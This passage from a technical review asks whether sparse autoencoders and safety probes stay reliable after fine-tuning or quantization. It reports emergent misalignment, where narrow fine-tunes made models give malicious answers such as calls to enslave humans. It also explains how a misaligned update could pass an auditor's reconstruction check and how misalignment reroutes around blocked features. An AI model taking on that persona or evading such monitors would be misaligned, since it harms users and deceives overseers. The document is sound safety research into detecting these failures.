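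Deshpande then trained SAEs on GPT-2 small with an extra penalty for disturbing linear readouts, the predictions of a linear probe fitted to the activations. Across three runs, these SAEs disturbed readouts 10.6–11.4% less than ordinary SAEs did, with nearly the same reconstruction error. When inserted into the model, they also kept its predictions on web text slightly closer to the original. But on a task that requires the model to choose the correct person's name, accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary SAEs. So even at the same layer and with nearly the same amount of error, the damage depended on where in the activations the error fell.

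This experiment compares two SAEs on one model, whereas an auditor has one SAE and two models, but the same algebra applies. An update could move the SAE's errors from unused directions into directions that matter for refusal, and the FVU would stay the same. Deshpande also warns that the readouts were refitted after compression. Applying the same rotation to every activation would leave all refitted readouts intact, but the rest of the network would receive inputs that its fixed weights could not process correctly.

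How much the network amplifies an error also depends on the layer. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replaced activations in Llama-3-8B with SAE reconstructions and measured how far the model's computation diverged from normal at each later layer. Errors introduced at layers 4 and 8 grew steeply within one or two layers, while those introduced at layers 24 to 30 hardly grew. The model's top prediction matched the original on 0.8% of tokens with the reconstruction at layer 4, and on 67% with it at layer 30. The early SAEs also started with larger errors, so amplification explains only part of the gap. Still, a single FVU tolerance for every layer is probably too lenient for the early ones.

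### Does an old SAE miss what LoRA adds?

The boldest claim on this point comes from Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*. The study trained LoRA adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32 on Gemma-2-9B, using 10,000 instruction-following examples. At six layers, from 5 to 38, it subtracted the base model's activations from the adapted model's and passed the difference $v$ through the base model's Gemma Scope SAE. It then computed

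$$\varepsilon = \frac{\lVert v - R(v) \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

An SAE that output only zeros would have an error equal to the length of the difference, a score of 1.0. The SAEs tested did worse in all 24 combinations of rank and layer, scoring from 1.13 to 2.46. Prasanth K concludes that tools trained on base-model activations may be "systematically blind" to what an adapter contributes.

The measurement doesn't support this. It uses $R(v)$, whereas the missed part $r$ uses $R(x+v) - R(x)$. The two would be equal if the SAE were linear, but it isn't. For example, suppose a feature fires only above a threshold of 5, and the update raises the activation along its direction from 20 to 22. The SAE's value for the feature also goes from 20 to 22. But if the SAE is given only the difference of 2, the feature doesn't fire, because 2 is below the threshold. An SAE that tracks the update perfectly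 can therefore score 1.0 on this test. It can easily score worse, because the decoder adds its offset $b_{dec}$ to every output. The offset cancels in $R(x+v) - R(x)$ but remains in $R(v)$.

The study's own figures fit this explanation fairly well. If the SAE responded to each difference with an irrelevant vector of length $c$, at right angles to the difference, the relative error would be

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{1 + c^2 / \lVert v \rVert^2}$$

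Solving for $c$ with the reported average lengths gives 41 to 42 at layer 5 for all four ranks, and 49 to 50 at layer 22. The SAE's output seems to have had about the same length whichever adapter produced the difference, as it would if a fixed offset dominated. This check is rough because it uses averages, and it fails at layers 32 and 38, where $c$ rises with rank, so something other than a fixed offset is affecting the output there.

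The fairer measure is $\lVert r \rVert / \lVert v \rVert$, computed from the SAE's reconstructions of the two whole activations. Because features switch on and off at thresholds, the SAE will miss part of any shift, so the tester would also have to compare the adapter's shift with random shifts of the same length.

The study's other evidence is harder to interpret. SAEs trained on the differences themselves had relative errors of only 0.34 to 0.65, so the differences have structure that a sparse dictionary can learn. The average best-match cosine between their features and the base SAE's was 0.071. The study compares this with an expected value of about zero for random directions, but the best of 16,384 random matches in 3,584 dimensions would score around 0.067, so the two dictionaries look about as unrelated as chance would make them. That could mean that the adapter writes in new directions.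 It could also reflect seed-to-seed variation in SAE training, and Prasanth K acknowledges that the study did not compare two SAEs trained on the base model.

The adapters also barely changed the model. On test prompts, the adapted model's outputs were identical to the base model's, and the similarity between their activations was at least 0.935 on CKA, a 0-to-1 index. If the old SAEs missed anything here, it had no visible effect on behaviour.

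### Similar activations, different features

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* avoids this mistake by running whole activations through the frozen SAE. It took the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B and fine-tuned all of its weights separately on four tasks, with 2,000 training examples each for three of them and 50 for tool calling. It then compared the model before and after on the same held-out text, using cosine similarity both for the raw activations and for the SAE's feature values. These are the results at layer 22, the deepest tested, with the largest SAE (262,144 features):

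| Fine-tuning task | Raw activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.976 | 0.873 |

At layer 7, raw similarity never fell below 0.996, but feature similarity stayed between 0.874 and 0.949. An auditor who looked only at raw similarity would have called all four models nearly unchanged.

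A high raw cosine similarity doesn't guarantee that a shift is small by the standard that FVU uses. If two vectors have equal lengths and a cosine of 0.96, their difference is 28% as long as either one. Activations also tend to share a large common component, which raises the cosine without distinguishing one token from another. Suppose the squared length is 500, of which 400 comes from the mean and 100 is variance. A cosine of 0.96 then allows a squared difference of 40, which is 40% of the variance. If an SAE missed all of that difference, its FVU could rise by as much as 0.4.

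The study compares similarities and gives no reconstruction error, so it doesn't show that reconstruction stayed good while the features changed. A sparse code with a quarter of a million entries is also bound to be less stable than the vector it encodes, so the fall to 0.557 can't all be meaningful, and the study has no random shift of equal size to compare it with. But the changes in the activations weren't random noise. At layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variance in the shift, depending on the task. At layer 22, the leading direction accounted for only 17% to 33%.

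Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, makes changes in individual features easier to study because it is mechanical and comes in steps. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) ran a frozen SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B over 500,000 tokens, before and after rounding the model's weights. For each of the 7,144 features that fired on more than one token in a thousand, Duan correlated the values from the two runs and counted the feature as surviving if the correlation exceeded 0.9.

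| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Features surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% |

Perplexity is the exponential of the prediction loss, so lower is better. At 7 bits the model apparently improved by this measure, even though nearly a fifth of its features degraded. At 6 bits about half of the features degraded, but none fell below a correlation of 0.5, so Duan describes them as blurred rather than destroyed.

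The perplexity column may be unreliable, because the unrounded Gemma model scored 458.5, whereas Pythia-70M, a model thirty times smaller, scored about 68 under a similar procedure. The tokenizers and text lengths differ, but such a large gap suggests a problem with how the test fed text to Gemma. A second procedure with longer contexts gave a baseline of 46.4, and perplexity still improved at 7 bits and also improved at 6. On Pythia, where the baseline looks more believable, perplexity rose at every step, by 2.3% at 7 bits and 14.7% at 6. The feature measurements don't depend on the perplexity figures, but the claim that perplexity misses the damage does, and the rise on Pythia was at least some sign of the damage.

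The paper measures feature correlations instead of FVU, but one of its findings explains why FVU would be slow to reflect damage from rounding. Weak features were the most likely to degrade at 6 bits. In the quarter of Gemma's features with the lowest peak activations, 5% survived, compared with 92% in the quarter with the highest. Squared error weights a feature by the square of its strength, so one that fires at strength 1 counts for a hundredth as much as one that fires at strength 10. FVU is therefore least sensitive to the features that rounding damages first. An auditor whose list includes a rare, faint feature, such as one for deception, should check that feature by itself.

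Blurring may also do more harm than single-feature correlations indicate. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that heavily quantized small models can still write rare words that they can no longer define. It suggests that each feature remains usable while combinations of many blurred features fail, but it does not test this.

### What an SAE certificate covers

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal offer something that sounds close to what the auditor wants, a certificate of SAE faithfulness. Their procedure treats the model with reconstructions in place as a stand-in for the original. It then derives an upper limit on the real model's expected loss $L$ that holds with high probability:

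$$L \le \hat{L}_{SAE} + \hat{\epsilon} + \Delta\hat{\eta} + \text{margin}$$

Here $\hat{L}_{SAE}$ is the measured loss of the stand-in, restricted to SAE features that appeared in an earlier calibration sample, and $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the average gap in loss that reconstruction causes. $\hat{\eta}$ is the share of test inputs that need features outside that sample, and $\Delta$ is the most the loss could change on any one input. The margin shrinks as the test sample grows.

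For Llama-3-8B at layer 30, with 10,000 test sequences, the limit is 7.92 bits per token. The model's actual loss is about 5.3 bits, and guessing uniformly among all tokens would give a loss of 16.97 bits. The certificate counts as informative if its limit is below the loss from uniform guessing, which is a very weak requirement. The SAEs at layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 still can't meet it with any amount of data, because their limits would stay above 16.97 bits even if the margin were zero.

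A certificate of this kind shows that the SAE retains enough for the model to predict text tolerably well. The framework explicitly excludes what the features mean and what they cause, and it covers only one frozen model at a time. Because the limit applies to an average over ordinary web text, versions 1 and 2 could both have a limit of 7.92 bits and still respond to harmful requests in opposite ways.

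The auditor could use one term, $\hat{\eta}$, to compare the two versions by collecting the calibration features on version 1 and measuring $\hat{\eta}$ on version 2. This would show how often the new model uses features that were absent from the version 1 sample. At layer 30, however, the calibration sample contains 99.7% of the dictionary, so hardly any features could count as new.

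## What do narrow low-rank fine-tunes show?

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security hole. The model wrote insecure code, as intended, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including some that called for enslaving humans. This effect, called emergent misalignment, is an obvious test case for a transfer check because a short fine-tune on one narrow skill changed the model's behaviour on unrelated topics.

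The test questions are open-ended. One is "hey I feel bored", and another asks what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second language model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish. *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that the original experiments produced misaligned answers about 20% of the time on GPT-4o and about 50% on the later GPT-4.1. The rate was 4.7% on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model fine-tuned with rank-32 LoRA. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the Qwen recipe, 6.6% of the coherent answers were misaligned (95% confidence interval 4.3% to 10.1%).

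### How small can the edit be?

A rank-32 adapter on all of a model's linear layers is still a fairly large edit. Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the smallest one that would work, and got down to a single rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix. At rank 1, the two thin matrices of LoRA shrink to two vectors, $a$ and $b$, and the edited matrix acts on its input $h$ like this:

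$$W'h = Wh + (a \cdot h)\,b$$

The edit adds the same direction $b$ for every input, and only the amount varies. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, $a$ and $b$ together contain 8,192 numbers, about 0.05% as many as the matrix. Later layers process the addition, so the shift there need not lie along $b$.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the OpenAI study that suggested SAEs as an early warning, summarises results from Turner and colleagues. Models as small as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying 99% coherent, and the team also tested models as small as half a billion parameters. The summary lists the smallest adapter, which was rank 1, separately from the highest misalignment rate, so the 40% may not be for a rank-1 adapter.

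Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, studied the activations of similar models. They computed a single direction by subtracting the mean activation over aligned answers from the mean over misaligned ones. Adding this direction to the original model made it misaligned. Removing it made many different misaligned models more aligned, including models other than the one it was computed from.

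Drake and Eberstadt measured the effects of a similar intervention in the Qwen2.5 family. In a model trained on openly harmful advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction cut the misalignment rate from 21% to 10%. They also found that adding a direction from one model to another that shared only its pre-training produced misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The direction is therefore a cause of the behaviour, but about half of the misalignment remained without it.

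Calling the misalignment direction "shared" also overstates how universal it is. The directions from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen had a cosine similarity of about 0.80, which fell to about 0.31 after whitening. Whitening rescales the activations so that every direction has equal variance, which discounts what all activations have in common.

### An old SAE can expose the change

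The persona-features study applied an old SAE to new models, as a transfer check would, but compared the features instead of scoring the reconstruction.

1. The researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using 136 billion tokens of pre-training text, and then froze it.
2. They ran it on the chat version of GPT-4o, before and after fine-tuning on bad data, using 44 prompts likely to bring out misalignment. They averaged each feature's value over all the tokens except the system message.
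3. They ranked the features by how much the average had risen, across nine models trained on obviously wrong answers, and took the top 1,000.
4. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 to see which ones caused misalignment. For the promising ones they then adjusted the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.
5. They kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. Pushing the other way along these directions reduced misalignment in the bad models.

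The most effective feature fires on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreak prompts that tell the model to play a role, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others concern sarcasm. The increase in the toxic persona feature's activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in their main comparison. Its activation also rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, though these models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment became visible at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

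This SAE was trained on the base model, and it was still good enough to find the cause of the misalignment after the model had been updated twice, first into a chat model and then into a misaligned one. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* justifies using it by citing earlier evidence that base-model SAEs transfer well, and adds that such a brief fine-tune should leave the representations much the same. The transfer check rests on the same premise, which the study relied on while examining models that recommended robbing banks. The researchers saw the change by comparing feature values, which an auditor who recorded only the FVU would not have had.

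She would probably have learned little from the FVU. The features used for steering are directions in the old dictionary, so the SAE should reconstruct a push along one of them with little extra error. A developer could make a push along the toxic persona feature permanent by adding it to a bias term at the SAE's layer, an ordinary weight update that would turn the model malicious. The reconstruction might be imperfect. This SAE allows only 64 active features per token, so a boosted feature may displace a weaker one, and the encoder may misjudge a push larger than any in its training data. A real fine-tune also changes far more than one feature. But the example shows that an update can make a model malicious by moving its activations only along directions already in the old dictionary.

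Fine-tuning can also weaken features. OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, used the same SAE to examine the 1,000 features whose activation dropped most after fine-tuning on bad advice. Many of those most effective at reducing misalignment concern answering questions and giving advice. The feature that dropped most fires most strongly on the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Steering with that feature alone, at 0.4 times the length of a typical activation, reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model, with under 1% of answers incoherent. Steering the original model away from such features often did little to make it misaligned, so OpenAI describes them as protective.

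### Does this hold for low-rank updates?

The persona-features study used full fine-tuning throughout, according to Drake and Eberstadt, so it doesn't settle the question for LoRA. In the closest low-rank equivalent, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained rank-32 adapters for four open instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B) on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 16.67% and 35% of the models' answers to the general questions were misaligned. For each of these models, they also trained a counterpart on good advice in the same field, and no counterpart gave more than 0.42% misaligned answers.

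They then ran public SAEs on both twins. Comparing the bad model with its twin, instead of with the original, cancels the changes that any medical fine-tune would cause. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation were more active in the bad model, while features for refusal and assistant identity were less active. Steering an aligned model with one Gemma 3 feature, which fires on attempts to unlock an "evil" mode, made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with 35% for the worst fine-tune. SAEs that predate a low-rank fine-tune can therefore also expose the misalignment it causes.

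Finding the important features took a lot of work, however. Only 7% to 27% of features shifted at all, but most of the 200 that rose furthest seemed unrelated to alignment and tracked things like prompt layout or conversation structure. The researchers picked about 30 candidates per model by reading descriptions of what the features fire on, and only a fifth of these caused misalignment when steered. Those that did all came from the middle layers. Features drawn at random from the same pool of shifted features almost never caused misalignment, so reading the descriptions helped. But how far a feature had shifted did not predict how much it mattered, so an auditor who replaced FVU with a simple measure of total feature change would still not know whether the change was dangerous.

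*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* tries to learn that connection with regression models. Its small SAE takes seconds to train, but the regressions need 100 to 160 checkpoints whose misalignment rates are already known. Most auditors will have one new model and no such set of checkpoints.

A list of known dangerous features has another weakness. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, identified features that cause misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a frozen SAE, and then tried to stop fine-tuning from changing them. They added a penalty to the training objective:

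$$\mathcal{L}_{block} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \in K^+} \max(0,\; z_k - z_k^{old})^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \max(0,\; z_k^{old} - z_k)^2\Big]$$

Here $z_k$ is the value of feature $k$ in the model under training, and $z_k^{old}$ is its value in the original model. $K^+$ contains features that rise with misalignment, and $K^-$ contains features that fall. The penalty is zero unless a feature in $K^+$ rises or one in $K^-$ falls. The penalty reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of bad training data, while the models still learned most of the narrow bad behaviour they were trained on.

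But with prolonged training, the misalignment came back. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found evidence that the model had rerouted it through other features or layers. An auditor who compares only the features on her list could therefore find them all unchanged from version 1 in a model that had become misaligned by another route. Drake and Eberstadt found something similar when they steered a model away from the misalignment direction while training it on bad medical advice. The misalignment rate rose from about 24% to about 50% in three separate training runs, whereas steering along random directions didn't raise it.

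### Rank, scale and training data

It would be natural to assume that a larger update is a more dangerous one. On Qwen2.5-32B with the insecure-code data, Drake and Eberstadt found the reverse. Rank-32 LoRA made 3.41% of the instruction-tuned model's answers broadly misaligned, while full fine-tuning on the same data made 0.34% misaligned. The base model showed the same pattern at lower rates, 1.84% against 0.06%. A separate series of runs varied only the rank:

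| LoRA rank | Broadly misaligned answers | Share of coherent prose answers that were misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |

The last column covers only prose answers because the higher-rank models often replied to ordinary questions with code, which can't count as misaligned prose. Prose fell from about 80% of answers at rank 1 to 12% at rank 64, and that alone would have lowered the middle column. Misalignment still fell among prose answers alone.

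Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update has too little capacity to build a dedicated insecure-coding skill, so training relies on a malicious persona that the model already has. Full fine-tuning, on their account, has enough capacity to build the narrow skill without the persona. Consistent with this, the cosine between the average activation shift and the misalignment direction was +0.17 at rank 1, +0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 after full fine-tuning.

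The lengths of those shifts matter more for the transfer check. The average shift had a length of about 88 after the rank-1 update and about 154 after full fine-tuning, even though the fully fine-tuned model stayed almost free of broad misalignment. If an old SAE missed the same fraction of both shifts, full fine-tuning would add about three times as much squared error, since $(154/88)^2 \approx 3.1$. A tolerance set between these two errors would reject the fully fine-tuned model and accept the malicious rank-1 model.

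Most of the movement also had little to do with misalignment. A cosine of 0.17 means that only about 3% of the rank-1 shift's squared length lay along the misalignment direction. In the main comparison, every fine-tune of the instruction-tuned model moved back towards the base model, with a cosine of 0.75 to 0.80. That movement accounts for 56% to 64% of the squared length, and the share was similar for secure and insecure code, and for LoRA and full fine-tuning. These figures describe average shifts in the later layers of one model family. Nobody ran an SAE on them, so the wrong ranking is only a prediction. Drake and Eberstadt also warn that some of their findings rest on a single training run.

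The effect of rank doesn't hold for all harmful data. When the researchers replaced insecure code with bad medical advice, full fine-tuning of the same 32B model produced about 22% misalignment. The effect of scale also depends on the data. On insecure code, the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5 stayed at or below about 2% misalignment at every rank, but full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced about 24% in the 7B model. The high rates that other groups report for small models also come from training on bad advice rather than code. An auditor therefore can't treat a small model, a high rank or a full fine-tune as a sign of safety without knowing the training data.

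The measured rate of misalignment also depends on the questions asked. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters for models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on bad advice, tutoring, critiques and summaries in medicine, finance and sports. Misalignment spread more easily between subjects than between tasks. For example, a model trained to give bad medical tutoring was more likely to misbehave when tutoring in finance than when critiquing medical material. Some prompts, such as a request to summarise a passage of mathematics, also leave little room for a coherent malicious answer.

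Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that average harmlessness scores could range from 73 to 99 across questions. In most of their LoRA runs, misalignment grew as the training loss fell, so a lightly trained checkpoint can look safer than a fully trained one.

The 44 prompts in the persona studies came from people who already knew what they were looking for, which an auditor usually doesn't. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* partly avoids this problem by also ranking features by how much they changed on the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100. Zhang and colleagues' finding that activations shift in similar directions on training prompts and unrelated test prompts may explain why. But the method requires access to the fine-tuning data, which an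 outside auditor may not get. The OpenAI researchers also left open how to tell which of the 100 features matter without a known bad behaviour to test for.

### The missing experiment

A short literature search found no published measurement of how well an old SAE reconstructs the activations of an emergently misaligned model. If the reconstruction score stayed within a normal tolerance, the case against the transfer check would be complete. Such a measurement may exist in an appendix, since several groups have had everything needed to make it.

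The counterexample currently combines findings from different models. Reconstruction stayed fairly good when developers turned base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families into chat models, but those updates were benign. The fine-tunes in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* and the LoRA adapters that Prasanth K studied were also harmless, and neither study settles how well an old SAE reconstructs the updated model. The OpenAI researchers and Vetter and colleagues used old SAEs to study features in misaligned models. Together, these findings make it likely that a misaligned model would pass, but nobody has yet shown this.

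The experiment would take little new work, because the SAEs, the bad-advice datasets and the fine-tuning code are all public. It could start from the two models that Vetter and colleagues trained, one on bad advice and one on good advice in the same field, with the original model as the baseline. Rank-1 and rank-8 versions of both would show whether the smallest edits are the hardest to detect. All the models should run at the same numerical precision, because rounding the weights alone disturbs SAE features.

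The tester would measure both FVU and loss recovered in the transfer check, using web text, ordinary conversations and the 44 prompts, and would give every model the same text instead of its own replies. The tester would also record the values of the known persona features from the same SAE on the same tokens, and each model's misalignment rate. The test would need several training seeds because the difference between twins may be very small.

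If the bad twin passed, with an FVU close to the good twin's and its persona features clearly raised, that single model would be a direct counterexample. If the bad twin's FVU rose well above the good twin's, the check would have some power to detect emergent misalignment, and the arithmetic that suggests otherwise would be missing something about how these models change. If both twins failed by the same amount, the check would catch the bad model only by also rejecting a harmless update, and the auditor would still have to compare features.

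## How accurate do probes remain after an update?

Frozen probes nearly always stay accurate after quantization, but fine-tuning damages them in close to half of the cases Duan tested. His study, the largest of its kind, covers two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and four kinds of probe, which he calls monitors. One detects harmful requests, another personal information, and a third high-stakes situations in synthetic prompts. The fourth uses XSTest and is called "refusal-compliance", although its labels describe whether a prompt is unsafe, not whether the model refused it.

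The twelve updates are five quantization methods and seven fine-tunes. For each model, Duan trained three rank-16 LoRA adapters, for general instructions, for safety and refusals, and for rewriting text to remove personal information. He tested each adapter as a separate add-on and merged into the weights. The seventh fine-tune, QLoRA, trains a safety adapter on top of a model already rounded to 4 bits.

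Each cell is one combination of model, monitor, update, layer and training subsample. The design had 2,880 cells, of which 2,520 were run. The other 360 needed quantized versions of Gemma that nobody had published. Every probe met the minimum starting AUC of 0.75 set in advance.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Fell by 0.05 or more | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 or NF4 quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
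| GPTQ or AWQ (weights only) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| W8A8 (weights and activations) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

The contrast between quantization and fine-tuning holds at any tolerance from 0.03 to 0.07, not just at 0.05. Across that range, fewer than 7% of the quantization cells fail, compared with more than 35% of the cells in each fine-tuning family.

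The percentages are less certain than they would be with 2,520 independent cells, because the 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from only eight trained adapters, four per model, and merging an adapter makes almost no difference to which cells fail. The 95% confidence interval for LoRA, 40% to 47%, treats the cells as independent, so it is too narrow. But Duan retrained a safety adapter with three random seeds, and the median change in AUC varied by at most 0.024.

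What the probe detects also matters a great deal:

| Monitor | Median starting AUC | Median change in AUC | Recall lost at 1% false positives | Recall lost at 5% false positives | Fell by 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 6.7 points | 13.8 points | 57.1% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 10.0 points | 8.7 points | 35.9% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 11.7 points | 6.9 points | 21.0% |
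| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 3.3 points | 1.7 points | 7.9% |

Recall is the share of true cases that the probe catches. A monitor that reads millions of ordinary prompts must raise very few false alarms, so recall at a 1% false-positive rate is closer to what its operator cares about than AUC is. The high-stakes probe's median loss across cells was only 0.014 in AUC, which passes easily, but 11.7 points in recall. A third of the cells are quantization cells, so the typical loss after fine-tuning is probably larger. The recall figure is also noisy, because each test set has at most about 150 negative examples, and a 1% false-positive rate amounts to only one or two of them.

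Duan offers two reasons why the personal-information probe is so fragile. The presence of a specific detail, such as a phone number, may be encoded along low-variance directions, which fine-tuning can easily displace. Two of the seven fine-tunes also changed how the model handles this kind of text. But retraining a behaviour doesn't always damage the related probe, since the safety adapter left the refusal-compliance probe comparatively stable.

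### Signals that moved

A probe can fail after an update because the model no longer represents the property or because it represents the property along a different direction. To distinguish these, Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cells. The new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC, so in most cases the information was still there.

He then tried to rescue the old probes without using any labels. He ran both versions of the model on the same unlabelled prompts and fitted a map $A$ from the new activations to the old ones. The old probe then scores the mapped activation:

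$$s(x_{new}) = w \cdot (A\,x_{new}) + b$$

In this experiment, 111 of 216 cells needed repair, and the map repaired all 111. A probe counts as repaired if it regains half of its lost AUC or gets back above 0.70, which is a lenient standard, but the average results were much better than that. The personal-information probe had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC and returned to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Maps fitted to shuffled pairs of activations made the probes worse, so the repair depends on a real correspondence between the two model versions.

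A probe's failure therefore doesn't show that version 2 has stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Repairing the probe with a map doesn't show that the update preserved the audited internals either. The label describes the prompt, which both versions read, so the map may recover the label from whatever the new activations retain about the text, even if version 2 organizes that information quite differently.

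Knowing which probes are likely to fail would reduce the need for re-measurement. Duan trained predictors to estimate the change in a probe's AUC from facts available before the update, such as the layer, the kind of update and the geometry of the old probe. For a family of updates missing from the training data, predicted and actual changes had an average rank correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For an unseen model the advantage was small (0.67 against 0.64), though this was a hard test because there were only two models.

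### Heavier updates, smaller losses

Tsatsos found that probes lost far less accuracy after updates that seem more extensive. He trained a harmful-request probe on each of four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He then ran each probe unchanged on two successors of its base model, the developer's instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled from the same base with 800,000 training examples.

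On XSTest, the AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.010 for the distilled models and between −0.006 and +0.027 for the instruction-tuned ones. Tsatsos repeated the test on 1,974 prompts from OR-Bench, a separate collection of toxic prompts and benign ones that sound harmful, and the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. All 16 comparisons would pass a tolerance of 0.05. The results agree with an earlier study he cites, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), which found that probes trained on base models often transfer to the instruction-tuned versions.

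Losses on some topics were larger than the average. With the layer fixed in advance, probes on the distilled Llama model lost 0.019 on average, but 0.125 on prompts about historical events and 0.062 on prompts about privacy. The two topic figures are rough because each comes from only 50 to 75 prompts, but the average would not reassure an auditor who needed the probe for historical events.

A small drop in an old probe's score after an update can also hide a larger shortfall against a new probe. In all eight cases, new probes trained on the successors scored 0.003 to 0.052 higher than the original probes had on the base models. The successors apparently separate harmful from harmless prompts slightly better, which may offset some of the old probe's loss. On the distilled Llama model, the old probe's AUC fell only from 0.908 to 0.897, but a new probe reached 0.930.

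### Why a rotation can leave the ranking intact

Tsatsos defines a model's safety direction as its mean activation over unsafe prompts minus its mean over safe ones. Distillation rotated this direction by 30.5 to 35.1 degrees, and instruction tuning by 17.1 to 33.6 degrees. It seems odd that a probe built for the old direction would still work after such a rotation.

The explanation starts with how AUC relates to distance. Suppose that the probe's scores for the two classes follow bell curves of equal spread, with means $d'$ spreads apart. Then

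$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. If each class forms a round cloud and the safety direction turns by an angle $\theta$ away from the probe's weight vector $w$, the distance between the means along $w$ shrinks by a factor of $\cos\theta$, and the spread stays the same. At 30 degrees the probe keeps 87% of the separation. A probe with an AUC of 0.95 would fall to about 0.92, and the direction would have to turn by about 39 degrees for the probe to lose 0.05.

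On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a new probe could find, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles alone. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was at right angles to $w$, where it can't affect the score. For example, suppose that in two dimensions $w$ points along the first axis, and the gap between the class means is $(2, 0)$ before the update and $(2, 1.2)$ after it. The gap has turned by 31 degrees, but the probe uses only the first coordinate, which is still 2. If the spread along that axis hasn't changed either, the AUC stays the same. The finding that old probes do better than the angles predict is tentative, because it rests on four model families and didn't appear consistently in the instruction-tuned models.

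A much smaller rotation can do more damage. Suppose the classes lie 2 apart along $w$ with a spread of 1, which gives an AUC of 0.92. An unrelated property, such as prompt length, varies at right angles to $w$ with a spread of 10. If the update rotates the activations by 11.5 degrees in the plane of the two directions, the score picks up a fifth of that unrelated variation. The score's spread rises to about 2.2, and the AUC falls to 0.73. Something like this could explain why probes for low-variance properties fail so easily, although nobody has tested it on Duan's models.

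The angle is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the AUC, and Tsatsos found no clear relation between the two. He also found that distillation rotated the safety direction about as much as 38 other directions, which he built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How".

### Wording and false alarms

A classifier that uses only the text of a prompt would pass every transfer check, because changing the model can't change its score. If a probe relies mostly on the same cues in the wording, its accuracy after an update is weak evidence that the model's representation of harm was preserved. To test for this, Tsatsos trained text-only classifiers on the same prompts as his probes. The best one counted short sequences of characters.

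On XSTest, whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words, this text classifier reached an AUC of 0.728, while the base-model probes reached 0.878 to 0.931. On OR-Bench, the classifier reached 0.640 and the probes 0.669 to 0.840. The weakest probe on OR-Bench, for Llama, beat the classifier by only 0.03, and their confidence intervals overlapped. The OR-Bench result for Llama is therefore a weak test of whether the model kept its internal representation of harm. Duan reports no text-only baseline, so it is unclear how much the same problem affects his probes.

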